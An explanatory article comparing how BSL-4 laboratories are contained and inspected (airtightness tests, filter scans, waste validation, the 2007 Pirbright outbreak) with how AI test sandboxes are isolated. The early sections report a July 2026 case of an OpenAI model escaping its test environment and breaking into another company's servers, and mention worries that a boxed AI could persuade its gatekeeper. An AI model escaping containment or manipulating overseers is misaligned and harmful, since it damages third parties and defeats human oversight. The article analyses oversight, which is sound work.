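# Inspecting a BSL-4 Laboratory and Inspecting an Isolated AI System

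## What isolation means in a BSL-4 laboratory and in an AI test system

Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) is the highest level of laboratory containment. Biologists use it for agents, such as Ebola virus, that cause severe or fatal disease and usually have no vaccine or treatment. AI developers call a test environment "isolated" when the AI system inside it is supposed to be unable to reach anything outside. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into another company's servers, CNN reporter Hadas Gold compared AI testing with virus research in *What went wrong*. She wrote that biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict regulations against leaks, while no such rules exist to stop AI agents from escaping.

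In the United States, most of the strictness in overseeing BSL-4 laboratories comes from guidance outside the regulations. The standard manual is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its foreword describes it as advisory and not intended as regulation, but acknowledges that some may use it that way. The binding text for laboratories holding listed pathogens and toxins ("select agents") is short: containment procedures "must be sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin". CDC's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Core Laboratories*, which federal inspectors fill in, lists that sentence beside dozens of specific expectations about walls, fans, drains and doors. According to the National Research Council's *Comparative Evaluation of Procedures and Regulations for Biocontainment Facilities* (2010),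 CDC bases its oversight and permits on the manual. So the law sets a general duty, and inspectors use the advisory detail to interpret it.

### Inside a BSL-4 laboratory

BSL-4 laboratories come in two designs. In a cabinet laboratory, the pathogen stays inside a row of Class III cabinets, airtight boxes that workers reach into through heavy built-in gloves. In a suit laboratory, workers wear one-piece suits that an air hose keeps inflated, so that air flows out through any tear. They still handle infectious material inside a more open cabinet or another containment device; CDC's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Suit Laboratories* rules out open vessels on an open bench. Most BSL-4 laboratories are suit laboratories, according to *Decontamination Validation of the BSL-4 Chemical Disinfectant Deluge Shower System* (2024), because cabinet lines are awkward for some tasks and generally unsuitable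 for large animals. Britain is the exception, having routinely used cabinet lines for some thirty years while laboratories in the US, Canada and the rest of Europe used suits, according to *Evaluation of the Operator Protection Factors Offered by Positive Pressure Air Suits*.

Biosafety specialists divide these barriers into primary and secondary containment. *Principles of Biosafety*, in the 1999 edition of BMBL, defined primary containment as the protection of staff and the immediate laboratory environment through good technique and safety equipment. Secondary containment protects the world outside the laboratory, and the University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* attributes it to the design and construction of the building. The UNC manual notes that where staff cannot use a cabinet, as in certain animal studies, their protective clothing may become the primary barrier.

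*A Review of Filovirus Work and Facilities* (filoviruses are the family that includes Ebola and Marburg) describes a cabinet line at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, in which eight Class III cabinets open off a single L-shaped spine. The air in the cabinets is more than 200 pascals below the pressure of the room and changes over 300 times an hour. Two hundred pascals is only about the pressure under two centimetres of water, but it is enough to make air flow into a small hole instead of out of it. The pressure in the spine is lower still, so air flows from each cabinet into the spine and not into the next cabinet, and staff can work on several pathogens at once.

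A worker enters a suit laboratory through a change room, where all personal clothing comes off, and an airlock with airtight doors. To leave, the worker takes a chemical shower, which disinfects the suit while it is still on, then passes through an inner "dirty" change room, a personal shower and an outer "clean" change room. A cabinet laboratory has no suit to disinfect, so the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Cabinet Laboratories* calls for only the two change rooms with a shower between them. (The programme, which CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together, registers and inspects laboratories that hold select agents.) In both designs the laboratory clothing stays behind, and staff treat it as contaminated.

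Fans hold the laboratory at a lower pressure than its surroundings, and exhaust air from a suit laboratory, like the air from a Class III cabinet, passes through two HEPA (high-efficiency particulate air) filters in series before it reaches the outside. Each filter is rated to stop at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across. In theory, two in a row would let through about one such particle in eleven million, provided that the second filter stops the same share of the particles that reach it as the first does. CDC's core checklist also requires spare exhaust fans and an interlock between the exhaust and supply fans. Without the interlock, the supply fans could keep running after the exhaust failed, which would raise the pressure in the room and push its air out through any gaps.

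Solid waste leaves through an autoclave, a steam steriliser with one door on each side of the laboratory wall. Its controls keep the outer door shut until a decontamination cycle has finished. Objects that steam would ruin go through a tank of disinfectant or a fumigation chamber instead. Liquid from sinks, floor drains and chemical showers must be treated, preferably by heat, before it enters the public sewer, but the checklist allows water from the personal showers and toilets to go down the drain untreated. So for liquids, the boundary of a suit laboratory runs through the changing area, inside the outer wall. In 2010 the National Research Council described a longer process at Fort Detrick, the US Army's research base in Maryland. Staff disinfected research wastewater chemically, held it in large tanks and heated it with injected steam before it joined the base's ordinary sewage on its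 way to the Monocacy River.

Live material also leaves on purpose, when one laboratory sends a sample to another. The sample travels in a sealed container inside a second, unbreakable one, and both pass through disinfectant or fumigation on the way out. A BSL-4 laboratory therefore has a small number of openings, and each has a treatment for what passes through it.

Many of those treatments are engineering controls, meaning physical features that contain the hazard whatever the staff do. The National Research Council found that all the laboratory-acquired infections on record at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick since the 1940s resulted from human activities, and none from a failure of engineering systems. No infections were reported in the surrounding community. That is a good record for the hardware, but it covers only one institution, and its early decades include years when the laboratory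 had little such hardware.

### An AI system under test

An AI test system has four parts. The first is the model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. On its own, a model can only produce text. The second part is a program, often called a scaffold or harness, that treats parts of that text as commands, runs them and feeds the results back to the model. This lets the model write files, execute code or open web pages. The third part is the machine the commands run on, commonly a virtual computer or a container, which is a partition that the operating system keeps separate from other partitions. The fourth is the network, with rules that determine which other machines this one may contact. Developers call the restricted environment in which the commands run a sandbox.

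Unlike a virus in a cabinet, an AI model need not be inside its sandbox. It often runs on specialised servers elsewhere and exchanges text with the sandbox over a connection. The sandbox encloses the place where the model's actions take effect.

Companies often remove a model's safety guardrails for a test so that they can see everything it is able to do, Gold explains, and this is when a sandbox matters most. Like a laboratory, a sandbox has openings. Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that OpenAI's sandbox was not completely cut off from the network. OpenAI said that its models had very limited access so that they could install resources they needed from third-party software that the company hosted internally. The equivalent opening in a laboratory is the autoclave, where safety depends on what happens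 to material as it passes through. But the opening in OpenAI's sandbox was a program, and it had a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's supplier knew about.

A sandbox consists mostly of settings that control what the system is allowed to reach, and somebody can change them without touching any equipment. Ji advised bringing back some of the physical work. She said companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there, instead of running everything in the cloud, and should be able to turn off a model's network access by hand during risky tests. The extreme form of physical isolation is an air gap, where a computer system has no network connection to the outside.

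Calling an AI system "isolated" can mean two things. The first is that nothing the system does has an effect beyond the environment set aside for it. The second is that nobody, whether an outside thief, an employee or the system itself, can take a copy of its weights. Either can be true without the other. A perfectly sealed sandbox does not protect weights stored on another server, and an agent can attack a stranger's website with ordinary commands even if its weights are well guarded. "AI isolation" usually means the first, and developers tend to discuss theft under the heading of security.

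Biologists have also had to separate biosafety, which concerns accidental exposure and release, from biosecurity, which concerns theft and misuse. According to the National Research Council's history, the guidelines that American and British bodies wrote in the 1970s dealt with accidents. Specialists did not recognise until the late 1990s that dangerous pathogens needed more protection from people with no legitimate use for them, and the question of who should have access drew serious attention only after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001.

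Before powerful AI systems existed, writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom discussed keeping one in a "box", with a narrow channel for questions and answers and a human gatekeeper. One of their main worries was that the system would persuade the gatekeeper to open the box. Developers have instead connected most of the systems they sell to the internet, because a system that can search, send messages and act in a customer's accounts is far more useful than one that can only answer questions. Claims of isolation today therefore mainly concern testing and developers' internal research on models before release.

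### Inspectability

Inspectability is the extent to which a competent outsider can establish that a boundary holds without relying on the operator's word. It depends on whether there is something to measure, whether there is a pass mark, whether the result stays true until the next test, and whether an outsider is allowed to look.

In a laboratory, an inspector can read pressure differences on a gauge and count the particles that get past a filter. The Federal Select Agent Program expects every filter housing on a Class III cabinet to have a port through which a technician can inject a test medium. In a sandbox, a reviewer can read the network rules and try forbidden connections one after another, but these tests cannot show that the system has no way out. Every flaw in the software is a possible exit, and the reviewer's list of things to try won't include flaws that nobody has found.

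Even in biology, only some of the standards for passing an inspection are precise. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Biosafety* requires that when a BSL-4 laboratory switches from emergency power back to normal power, the containment areas never push air towards the areas outside them. Other standards leave more to the operator. CDC's core checklist calls for negative pressure without giving a figure, and the yearly retest compares the facility with its own documented design, so an inspector is partly checking the laboratory against a standard the laboratory set. An AI developer that tests its own sandbox, with no outside rule to meet, sets the entire standard itself.

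How long a test result stays true depends on how easily the barrier can change. The core checklist calls for tests before a laboratory opens, every year after that, and after any significant modification. Between tests, staff check the essential systems each day before work begins, and alarms sound if the ventilation drifts from its design values. Filters and seals wear out slowly, and rebuilding a wall or replacing a fan takes people and tools and tends to leave traces. In a sandbox, one engineer can open a network rule in seconds and close it again afterwards. Anyone who wants to rely on Monday's sandbox test on Thursday therefore needs some way of knowing that the same settings are still in place.

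American laboratories that hold select agents must submit a biosafety plan to register, and federal inspectors walk through their rooms. Once an inspector has entered anything in the checklist, the form counts as "Sensitive Select Agent Information", so people who live near a BSL-4 laboratory can read the questions but not the answers. According to Gold, AI developers had no such rules in July 2026, so each developer largely decided whether outsiders saw its test environment at all.

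## How the air barrier of a BSL-4 laboratory is tested

American officials wrote a detailed policy on testing BSL-3 laboratories, one containment level down, before they wrote one for BSL-4. They saw a need for a similar BSL-4 policy, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement for BSL-4 and ABSL-4 Laboratory Verification* (2023), a set of slides for the laboratories they regulate. They released a draft for public comment in January 2022 and published the final version in February 2023 as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety Level 4 (BSL‑4)/Animal BSL‑4 (ABSL‑4) Laboratory Facility Verification Requirements* (2023).

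The policy applies to BSL-4 laboratories that store or use select agents. Each must verify its ventilation before opening, yearly and after major changes, on the same schedule as the rest of the laboratory, and also after fixing a major problem. Officials defined a year as 365 days. Without this definition, a laboratory could have tested in January of one year and December of the next, 23 months apart.

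Like CDC's core checklist, the policy gives few numbers. For filters it specifies "appropriate acceptance criteria", so the laboratory or its contractor has to supply the figure. Canada publishes more numbers. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Canadian Biosafety Standard, Third Edition* (2022) requires CL4 laboratories, the equivalent of BSL-4, to repeat most of the tests described below at least once a year.

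### Pressure and the direction of airflow

Staff monitor the laboratory's negative pressure with differential pressure gauges, which compare the pressure on the two sides of a wall. The gauges send their readings to a building automation system, a set of computers that controls the fans, records the readings and sounds the alarms.

The pressure differences are small. *Boundary Integrity Testing of CL3 (BSL3) Biological Containment Laboratories* (Ziegler and Tremblay, 2019), a white paper from the engineering firm Merrick, quotes a US Department of Agriculture guideline of 0.05 inches of water, or about 12 pascals, while atmospheric pressure is roughly 101,000 pascals. A gauge that had drifted by 10 pascals could therefore show a safe reading in a room with almost no inward pull. The Federal Select Agent Program requires BSL-4 laboratories to recalibrate their gauges, pressure sensors and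 automation system every year. For BSL-3 laboratories, it only recommends yearly calibration of the gauges.

A gauge measures the pressure difference between two points. To see which way air is moving at a door, a technician uses a smoke pencil, a small device that gives off a thread of smoke without pushing the air. The Public Health Agency of Canada requires this test at every door where the design depends on inward airflow, and the smoke must drift towards the area of higher containment. The technician also holds the pencil to the seals around pipes, cables, windows and pass-through equipment such as autoclaves.

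Ziegler and Tremblay report that Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers smoke testing inherently sensitive but warns that its limits depend heavily on the tester's skill. The Public Health Agency of Canada suggests keeping video recordings of the tests on file, which would let someone who was not in the room check the tester's judgement.

### Doors and airlocks

An airlock works only if at least one of its doors is shut. A mechanical or electronic interlock stops a person from opening one door while the other is open. To test it, a technician opens each door in turn and checks that the other stays shut. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to check interlocks and their manual overrides routinely, in addition to the yearly tests. People need an override to get out in an emergency, but if it sticks on, the airlock has no working interlock.

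The doors close against gaskets. Some gaskets compress as the door shuts, and others inflate once it has shut. The Public Health Agency of Canada defines an airtight door as one that lets no air past in normal operation, so smoke held to its edge should not move in either direction. Gaskets age, and inflatable ones can deflate. American laboratories must verify door gaskets every year and replace any that are defective.

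### The pressure decay test

A BSL-4 room needs to be airtight because its fans, which keep air flowing inward, are sometimes off. Ziegler and Tremblay explain that staff usually isolate a room from the ventilation system before they fumigate it. With no inward airflow, the fumigant can leak through cracks into neighbouring rooms, where it is a hazard to people, and its concentration in the fumigated room falls. Ziegler and Tremblay were writing about BSL-3 laboratories, but a BSL-4 room has the same problem whenever its fans stop.

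The pressure decay test measures how airtight the room is. Staff close the doors and the dampers, the movable plates that shut off the ducts. They lower the pressure in the room by a set amount, stop pumping, and watch the gauge as air leaks back in. Some laboratories raise the pressure instead and watch it fall. The test usually starts at a pressure difference of 500 pascals, which pushes on a door of two square metres with a force equal to the weight of about 100 kilograms.

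The criterion that engineers quote most often allows a room's pressure difference to fall from 500 pascals to no less than 250 in 20 minutes, in two consecutive tests. Ziegler and Tremblay found it in the 2015 edition of the Canadian standard and, in nearly the same words, in the 2012 design standard of the US Department of Agriculture's research service, which applies it to BSL-3-Ag (agricultural BSL-3) laboratories. At the National Institutes of Health, Memarzadeh (2006), in *BSL-4 Pressure Decay Equivalency Test*, treated the same limit, written as a 50% loss from two inches of water in 20 minutes, as the standard test for BSL-4 and worked out an equivalent test to give engineers more flexibility.

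The Public Health Agency of Canada has since changed the starting pressure for its test. The 2022 edition still allows a loss of up to 50% in 20 minutes, in two consecutive tests, but the test now starts at the room's "maximum operational pressure", which depends on the laboratory. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program's 2023 policy requires staff to look for cracks and verify the integrity of the shell, and notes that they "may" use pressure decay testing to do it. An American BSL-4 laboratory can therefore satisfy the policy without measuring how airtight its rooms are.

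The permitted leak follows from the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the quantity of air, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. If the volume and the temperature stay the same, the pressure changes in proportion to the quantity of air. For a room of 200 cubic metres that just passes the 500-pascal test:

leaked air = V × ΔP / atmospheric pressure = 200 × 250 / 101,325 ≈ 0.5 cubic metres

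That is 0.25% of the air in the room, or about 0.4 litres a second over 20 minutes. According to Ziegler and Tremblay, flows below about 2 litres a second are hard to measure accurately, which helps to explain why engineers time a change in pressure instead of measuring the flow directly. By the standard formula for flow through an opening, all the cracks in the room could add up to no more than a round hole about 6 millimetres across. For BSL-3 rooms, Merrick usually specifies a limit of 2% of the room's volume per minute at 500 pascals. For the same room that is 4 cubic metres a minute, more than a hundred times what the BSL-4 room could leak.

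Because V appears in the formula, a room twice as large may leak twice as much air and still pass. Australia and New Zealand instead recommend a maximum of 2 litres a second at 200 pascals for their top two containment levels, whatever the size of the room. Ziegler and Tremblay object that a fixed limit forces a builder to make a large room proportionally tighter than a small one with the same materials and methods. Defenders of the limit reply that it pushes designers towards smaller, safer rooms, and that all the extra air a large room is allowed to leak might escape at one point during fumigation. At 200 pascals, the 200-cubic-metre room above would leak roughly a quarter of a litre a second, so the Australian limit is several times looser than the pressure decay test for a room of that size.

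Temperature complicates the test. In a sealed room, pressure rises and falls with absolute temperature, so a drift of one degree Celsius at room temperature changes it by:

ΔP = atmospheric pressure × ΔT / T = 101,325 × 1 / 293, or about 345 pascals

A temperature drift of about 0.7 °C changes the pressure in a sealed room by about 250 pascals, which is the entire loss the test permits. If the room is below the pressure of its surroundings, warming shrinks the difference and can make a sound room fail, while cooling widens it and can hide a leak. A room that leaks enough to lose 400 pascals in 20 minutes should clearly fail, but if it also cools by half a degree, the gauge shows a loss of only about 227 pascals and the room passes.

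Temperature is hard to hold steady during the test because the ventilation that normally controls it is off while lights and equipment still give out heat. Testers therefore need to let the room settle first and record its temperature along with the pressure. The weather can also interfere, since a fall of one hectopascal in outside pressure during the test changes the difference across the wall by 100 pascals. Requiring two consecutive passes makes a favorable drift less likely to decide the result, though steady cooling through both tests could still help a room pass.

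The test also does not show where a leak is. Ziegler and Tremblay recommend first looking for leaks with smoke or soap bubbles, repairing any that are found, and then testing the room as a whole.

Smaller enclosures go through similar tests. Under the American standard for biological safety cabinets, the ventilated boxes in which staff open their samples, a cabinet must hold a pressure of 500 pascals to within 10% for ten minutes. The Public Health Agency of Canada requires a yearly check of every positive-pressure suit, in which a technician inflates it and inspects its seams, closures and filters. Technicians also test the breathing-air supply with the maximum number of suits in use, including the switch to the backup supply.

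### Exhaust filters

The 99.97% rating of each of the two HEPA filters in the exhaust applies to a filter that is undamaged and properly seated. Air can get past an installed filter through a tear in the filter sheet or a badly seated gasket, so technicians test each one in place.

Technicians release a fine aerosol, often oil droplets, upstream of the filter and measure its concentration. They then move a probe slowly over the whole downstream face of the filter and along its frame. The probe feeds an aerosol photometer, which detects particles by the light they scatter, and a pinhole makes the reading jump at one spot. If they took only an average sample from the duct, clean air from the rest of the filter would dilute the leak. The Public Health Agency of Canada requires this scan every year and accepts a simpler probe test where scanning is not possible.

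Testers commonly reject a filter if any spot lets through more than 0.01% of the upstream concentration. This limit isn't necessarily stricter than the filter's rating, which allows 0.03% of 0.3-micrometre particles through. Much of the test reading comes from larger droplets, which a filter catches more easily.

If a million particles of 0.3 micrometres reach the first filter, at 99.97% efficiency it lets through 300. The second filter lets through 0.03% of those, or 0.09 of a particle on average. If 0.1% of the air also leaks around the gasket of each filter, about 1,300 particles pass the first filter and between one and two pass the second, nearly twenty times as many as before. The filter sheets are undamaged in this example, so only a test of the installed filters would find the leak.

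A pair of filters can also hide a fault in one of them. If the second filter were missing, the first would still let only 300 of the original million particles into the exhaust. A tester who sampled only the final exhaust could easily miss the problem, so each filter needs its own scan.

The ducts and housings around the filters are also part of the barrier, since air that hasn't reached a filter is still contaminated. The Public Health Agency of Canada requires a pressure test of this ductwork when a laboratory is new. The stricter of its two limits allows a leak of 0.1% of the duct's volume per minute. Staff then visually inspect the accessible housings and ducts every year for cracks and deformation.

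### Failures on purpose

A laboratory can pass all the tests described above and still leak when a fan breaks, so the Federal Select Agent Program requires staff to make the ventilation fail and record what happens.

Testers first stop the supply and exhaust fans to check that the spare fans take over. Exhaust failure is more dangerous than supply failure, and airtightness makes it worse. If the supply delivers ten room volumes of air an hour and the exhaust stops completely, the pressure in a perfectly sealed room rises by about 280 pascals every second. The room would lose its usual negative pressure in a fraction of a second, so the interlock between the fans has to act quickly.

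Staff also cut the normal power and let the automatic backup take over. The fans slow during any gap between the two power sources, and the supply and exhaust fans may slow at different rates. Finally, staff test the switch back to normal power separately, because the fans and their controls must adjust again. If the supply recovers before the exhaust, the room's pressure can become positive even though nothing is broken.

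All three tests require that no air from the containment area escape past the boundary. The laboratory can use pressure records from its building automation system as evidence, but the policy sets no recording interval. A system that logged the pressure once a minute could miss a two-second reversal.

Under the Federal Select Agent Program's older policy for BSL-3 laboratories, a brief, weak positive pressure is not necessarily a reversal of airflow. The laboratory may repeat the test with a smoke stick, or dry ice in a container of water, at the foot of the closed door to see whether air comes out. Air that gets only as far as the anteroom does not count as an escape, because the anteroom is inside the boundary. The policy is also more lenient than the BSL-4 requirements in other ways. A BSL-3 laboratory with no spare exhaust fan can pass if its airflow stops without reversing, and once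 officials have approved its first failure tests, it need not repeat them unless it makes a major change or has a major problem. A BSL-4 laboratory must show that its spare fans and backup power work, and repeat this every 365 days.

Canada tests for failures far less often. The Public Health Agency of Canada requires these simulations when a laboratory is new and every ten years after that, and the laboratory passes if there is no "sustained" reversal of airflow at the critical doors. Staff do test the emergency power every year under a realistic electrical load. Canada also requires a yearly airtightness figure, which is optional in the United States. The Canadian schedule is therefore better suited to finding slow wear in walls and seals, and the American schedule, with its yearly failure tests, to finding faults in fans and their controls.

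Laboratories must also keep contaminated air from flowing back up the supply duct when the fans stop. They do this with HEPA filters or with dampers that close automatically. Where a damper is the main protection, Canadian testers close it and use smoke at an air outlet to confirm that no air is moving.

### Retesting after a change

The Federal Select Agent Program requires a laboratory to verify its ventilation again after any major change, because the results of the last yearly test may no longer describe the building. Major changes include repairs to fans, dampers and control systems, structural work in the containment area, and adding or removing a cabinet with its own exhaust duct. Such a cabinet takes air from the room, so connecting one changes the balance between supply and exhaust even if nobody touches the fans. The laboratory must also retest after resolving a major problem, such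 as repeated ventilation failures, alarms that don't work or a failed interlock between the supply and the exhaust.

The list of major changes includes changes to the logic programming of the building automation system, even though these involve no work on the ducts or fans. That program can determine how long the system waits before starting a spare fan, the order in which fans restart after a power cut, and the pressure at which an alarm sounds. An engineer can alter any of these from a keyboard, and the ducts and gauges will look the same afterward. The air barrier of a BSL-4 laboratory therefore relies partly on software.

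The policy deals with this by testing how the building behaves, so nobody has to prove that the new program is correct. Staff again stop the fans and switch over the power, then check the pressure records to see whether the program still keeps the air in. This works because the program has a narrow job and the most important failures are few enough to stage one by one. These tests would miss a fault that appears only in a combination of events that nobody staged.

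The retest also depends on somebody noticing a change. The Federal Select Agent Program's inspection checklist for the policy lists programming changes separately, with boxes for "yes", "no" and "not applicable". An inspector would probably notice a new fan, but a change to the code isn't visible in the plant room. Unless the laboratory keeps a reliable log of programming changes, an inspector has little way of knowing whether "not applicable" is correct.

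## How waste treatment in a BSL-4 laboratory is tested, and where it has failed

Laboratories check that waste treatment equipment reaches its settings, such as temperature and time, and separately check that a cycle at those settings kills the virus. They can't test the treatment by counting what gets through, as technicians do with an air filter, because the waste has to leave the building and no gauge can tell live virus from dead virus.

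### From the drain to the sewer

The laboratory's liquid waste runs into an effluent decontamination system, which sterilises it before discharge. These systems use heat or chemicals and treat waste in batches or as a continuous flow, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's training slides, *Effluent Decontamination Systems (EDS)* (2023).

In a batch system, waste collects in a tank. When the tank is full, its valves close, and the plant heats the liquid, holds it at a set temperature for a set time, and then opens the drain. In a continuous-flow system, the waste moves through a heated pipe. If the pipe holds 100 litres and the pump moves 10 litres a minute, the liquid is heated for about ten minutes. If the pump speeds up to 20 litres a minute, that time halves, even though the thermometer still shows the right temperature.

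Filling a tank pushes air out through a vent, and that air may carry the pathogen, so a BSL-4 tank needs two vent filters in series or one filter with a double membrane. Many of these filters are made of water-repellent plastic. Technicians usually test them yearly by pressing water against one side and measuring how much gets through. They could instead use the oil aerosol that they use on room filters, but most makers of these membranes advise against it because nobody knows what the oil does to the plastic. The Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL-3/ABSL-3 and BSL-4/ABSL-4 Verification* warns that staff who open the housing to change a filter may have to file the form for reporting a release if they haven't decontaminated the housing first.

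The settings that matter are temperature, pressure, time and volume. Volume matters because a fuller tank takes longer to heat, and because the same dose of disinfectant is weaker in more liquid. Most tanks have two sensors at each monitoring point, so staff can notice when one drifts from the other. The Federal Select Agent Program advises staff to check batch records for tanks that have begun to heat or drain more slowly, which can be an early sign of a failing part. Every year the laboratory must check the gauges, alarms and leak detectors and confirm that the plant still holds its settings.

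Even a perfect batch record shows the temperature only at the sensor, and the coldest part of the tank may be cooler. It also can't show that the chosen temperature and time are enough to kill what is in the waste.

### Showing that the cycle kills

Biological validation fills both gaps. It usually relies on biological indicators, which are strips or small vials carrying a known number of bacterial spores, often about a million. Spores are the dormant form that some bacteria take to survive harsh conditions. The tester puts indicators in the waste, runs a normal cycle, then incubates them in nutrient broth. If anything grows, some spores survived.

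Testers generally check heat treatment with spores of the bacterium *Geobacillus stearothermophilus*. An hour at 60 °C is enough to inactivate Ebola virus, whereas these spores can survive boiling, so a cycle that kills them should kill the virus with a wide margin. The bacterium does not normally infect people, so a failed test doesn't release a dangerous pathogen into the sewer. An organism that resists heat may not resist a given chemical, so a chemical system needs an indicator that resists the chemical it uses.

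Heat kills spores at a roughly constant rate. If D is the time that kills 90% of them, N0 the starting number and t the length of exposure, then:

survivors = N0 × 10^(−t/D)

Take a million spores and a D of 2 minutes, a realistic value for this species in steam at 121 °C. After 16 minutes:

survivors = 1,000,000 × 10^(−16/2) = 0.01

Sixteen minutes is eight periods of 2 minutes, and each period cuts the number of live spores tenfold. That leaves an average of 0.01 live spores per strip, so about one strip in a hundred would still have a live spore on it.

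After only 12 minutes, the expected number of survivors on a strip is one. By chance, about 37% of strips would have none and would look like strips from an adequate cycle, so a single clean strip is weak evidence that the cycle was adequate. If a tester placed five strips in different parts of the tank, the chance that all five came out clean after 12 minutes would be under 1%.

The formula also shows why the yearly calibration matters. For this spore, a 10 °C drop makes D roughly ten times longer, so a 3 °C drop about doubles it. If a faulty sensor let the tank run 3 °C too cool, D would be 4 minutes, and the same 16 minutes would leave about 100 of the original million spores alive.

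The calculation assumes that every organism gets the same heat or the same dose of chemical. Organisms inside a clump of tissue or protein may get much less, so a successful test with clean water is weak evidence that the treatment will work in a tank full of solids. The Federal Select Agent Program requires BSL-4 laboratories to repeat biological validation at least once a year. BSL-3 laboratories must repeat it "routinely", which each laboratory has to define for itself, and whenever they change the tank's operating settings.

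### Autoclaves, chemical showers and fumigation

For solid waste, too, checking the machine's settings is separate from checking that it kills. An autoclave records the temperature and time of each cycle, and staff check its door seals, its interlocks and the seal where the machine passes through the laboratory wall. Steam has to reach the waste to kill anything in it, and air trapped inside a bag can keep the steam out. Staff test how well the autoclave removes air with the Bowie-Dick test, which uses a heat-sensitive sheet in the middle of a standard pack. If the sheet changes colour unevenly, the machine did not remove all the air. Chemical indicators change colour under set conditions, which shows that one spot in a load reached those conditions. Spores placed at that spot show whether the cycle killed them.

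For tissue digesters, which dissolve animal carcasses in chemicals, the Federal Select Agent Program tells staff to keep each load no heavier than the load used in the validation test.

The programme's yearly requirements for chemical showers focus on delivery, covering the parts that spray the disinfectant, the alarms, and the liquid's electrical conductivity. Diluted disinfectant usually conducts better than water alone, so a low reading can reveal a weak mixture. These checks can't show whether the spray reached a fold under the arm of a suit. The programme does call for biological indicators when a room is fumigated. Testers can put spore strips behind equipment and in corners, where gas arrives slowly, and some spores may survive if the room leaks fumigant.

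### Pirbright, 2007

On 3 August 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a beef farm in Surrey, about 4.5 kilometres from Pirbright, the only site in the country allowed to work with the live virus. Pirbright was a high-containment site for animal pathogens, not a human BSL-4 laboratory. Foot-and-mouth disease is serious in cattle, pigs and sheep but poses no danger to people. The site had many of the barriers of a BSL-4 laboratory, including negative pressure, double exhaust filters, exit showers and waste treatment, but its older research laboratories were not airtight.

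The government asked the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, to investigate, and asked Brian Spratt of Imperial College London to lead an independent review. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) described how responsibility was divided at Pirbright. A public research council owned the site and leased it to the Institute for Animal Health, which sublet part of it to Merial, a vaccine company. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed and inspected both tenants, and also paid for about 65% of the institute's work at Pirbright.

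Both tenants disinfected their own liquid waste with chemicals and discharged it into shared underground pipes. The pipes led to a plant where the institute treated the waste again, adding caustic soda and holding it at pH 12 for 24 hours. Because the first treatment might leave live virus in the waste, the pipes between the two treatments counted as part of the site's containment. Defra had told Merial this in a letter in August 2004.

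Nobody had shown how well Merial's first treatment worked. Merial grew the virus in 6,000-litre vessels and spun the liquid to remove the remains of the cells. It then left this semi-solid debris in 0.4% citric acid for two or three days without stirring. Citric acid is an approved disinfectant for this virus, but neither Merial nor Defra had data on how well it worked inside clumps of protein. Merial's site director thought that the debris might hold as much as 10% of the virus. Spratt worked out what that could mean for the two batches that Merial grew in July, supposing that the acid killed 99.99%:

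virus grown = 12,000 litres × 10 billion infectious units per litre = 1.2 × 10^14

virus in the debris = 10% of that = 1.2 × 10^13

survivors = 1.2 × 10^13 × 10^(−4) = 1.2 × 10^9, or about a billion

An infectious unit is the smallest amount that can infect sensitive cells in a dish, and inhaling about a dozen units infects half of exposed cattle. The institute used only about 12 millilitres of the same strain that month. If all of it had gone through an equally effective treatment, about 12,000 units would have survived. The percentage killed therefore means little unless the starting number is known. To bring the expected number of survivors in Merial's debris down to 0.01, the acid would have had to achieve about fifteen tenfold reductions instead of four.

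Merial's licence required chemical treatment that left the pathogen "no longer infectious", which is hard to reconcile with Defra's letter accepting that the waste might still be contaminated. The Health and Safety Executive nevertheless found that Merial had met its duty to treat its waste before passing it on, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). Merial relied on the caustic soda plant to complete the treatment, so waste that might still be contaminated had to travel there first.

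The pipes were mostly clay, some of them perhaps 50 years old. A survey for the Health and Safety Executive found misaligned joints, corrosion, tree roots and water seeping in, and the worst stretch carried Merial's waste. Spratt noted that these defects would not be a major concern in an ordinary drain, but they were a breach in a pipe that had to contain live virus. The investigators also found manholes without tight seals and calculated that one could overflow when Merial's pumps ran.

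The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) describes the likely route by which the virus reached the farm. Contaminated water leaked into the soil, construction work near the drains disturbed the soil, and some vehicles that picked it up drove past the farm. The investigators found no sign that the virus had escaped through the air system or in solid waste, or that anyone had released it on purpose.

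The evidence for this route is circumstantial. The virus from the farm differed from Merial's stock at five points in its genetic sequence and from one of the institute's stocks at six, and that difference is too small to show which stock the virus came from. Nobody had found live virus in the pipe, and Spratt pointed out that the drains had probably leaked for months or years without starting another outbreak. The timing is also tight. Heavy rain on 20 July may have brought virus to the surface, but Merial did not release the first batch of debris until 22–23 July, and the farm's cattle caught the disease by 25 July at the latest. Waste from cleaning the vessels may have entered the drains earlier. Even so, both investigations considered the drains the most probable source.

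The people responsible for the drains already knew what condition they were in. The institute ran the treatment plant, and the shared pipes lay under its land, but the tenants had not agreed how much of the pipework Merial should pay for. The institute, Merial, Defra and the research council had exchanged letters about replacing the pipes since 2003, discussing costs, specifications and plans to rebuild the site, but nobody provided the money.

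Defra's inspectors had visited regularly. In December 2006 they found the institute satisfactory overall, and Defra then let it report twice a year instead of every quarter. At Merial, Defra concentrated on waste because a separate agency inspected vaccine production. The two did not exchange reports. Merial's site director told Spratt that infectious virus very likely entered the pipe, but the institute's biosafety officer did not know this. An inspector walking the site could not have seen roots inside a buried pipe, but an ordinary drain survey would have found them, as one did within weeks of the outbreak.

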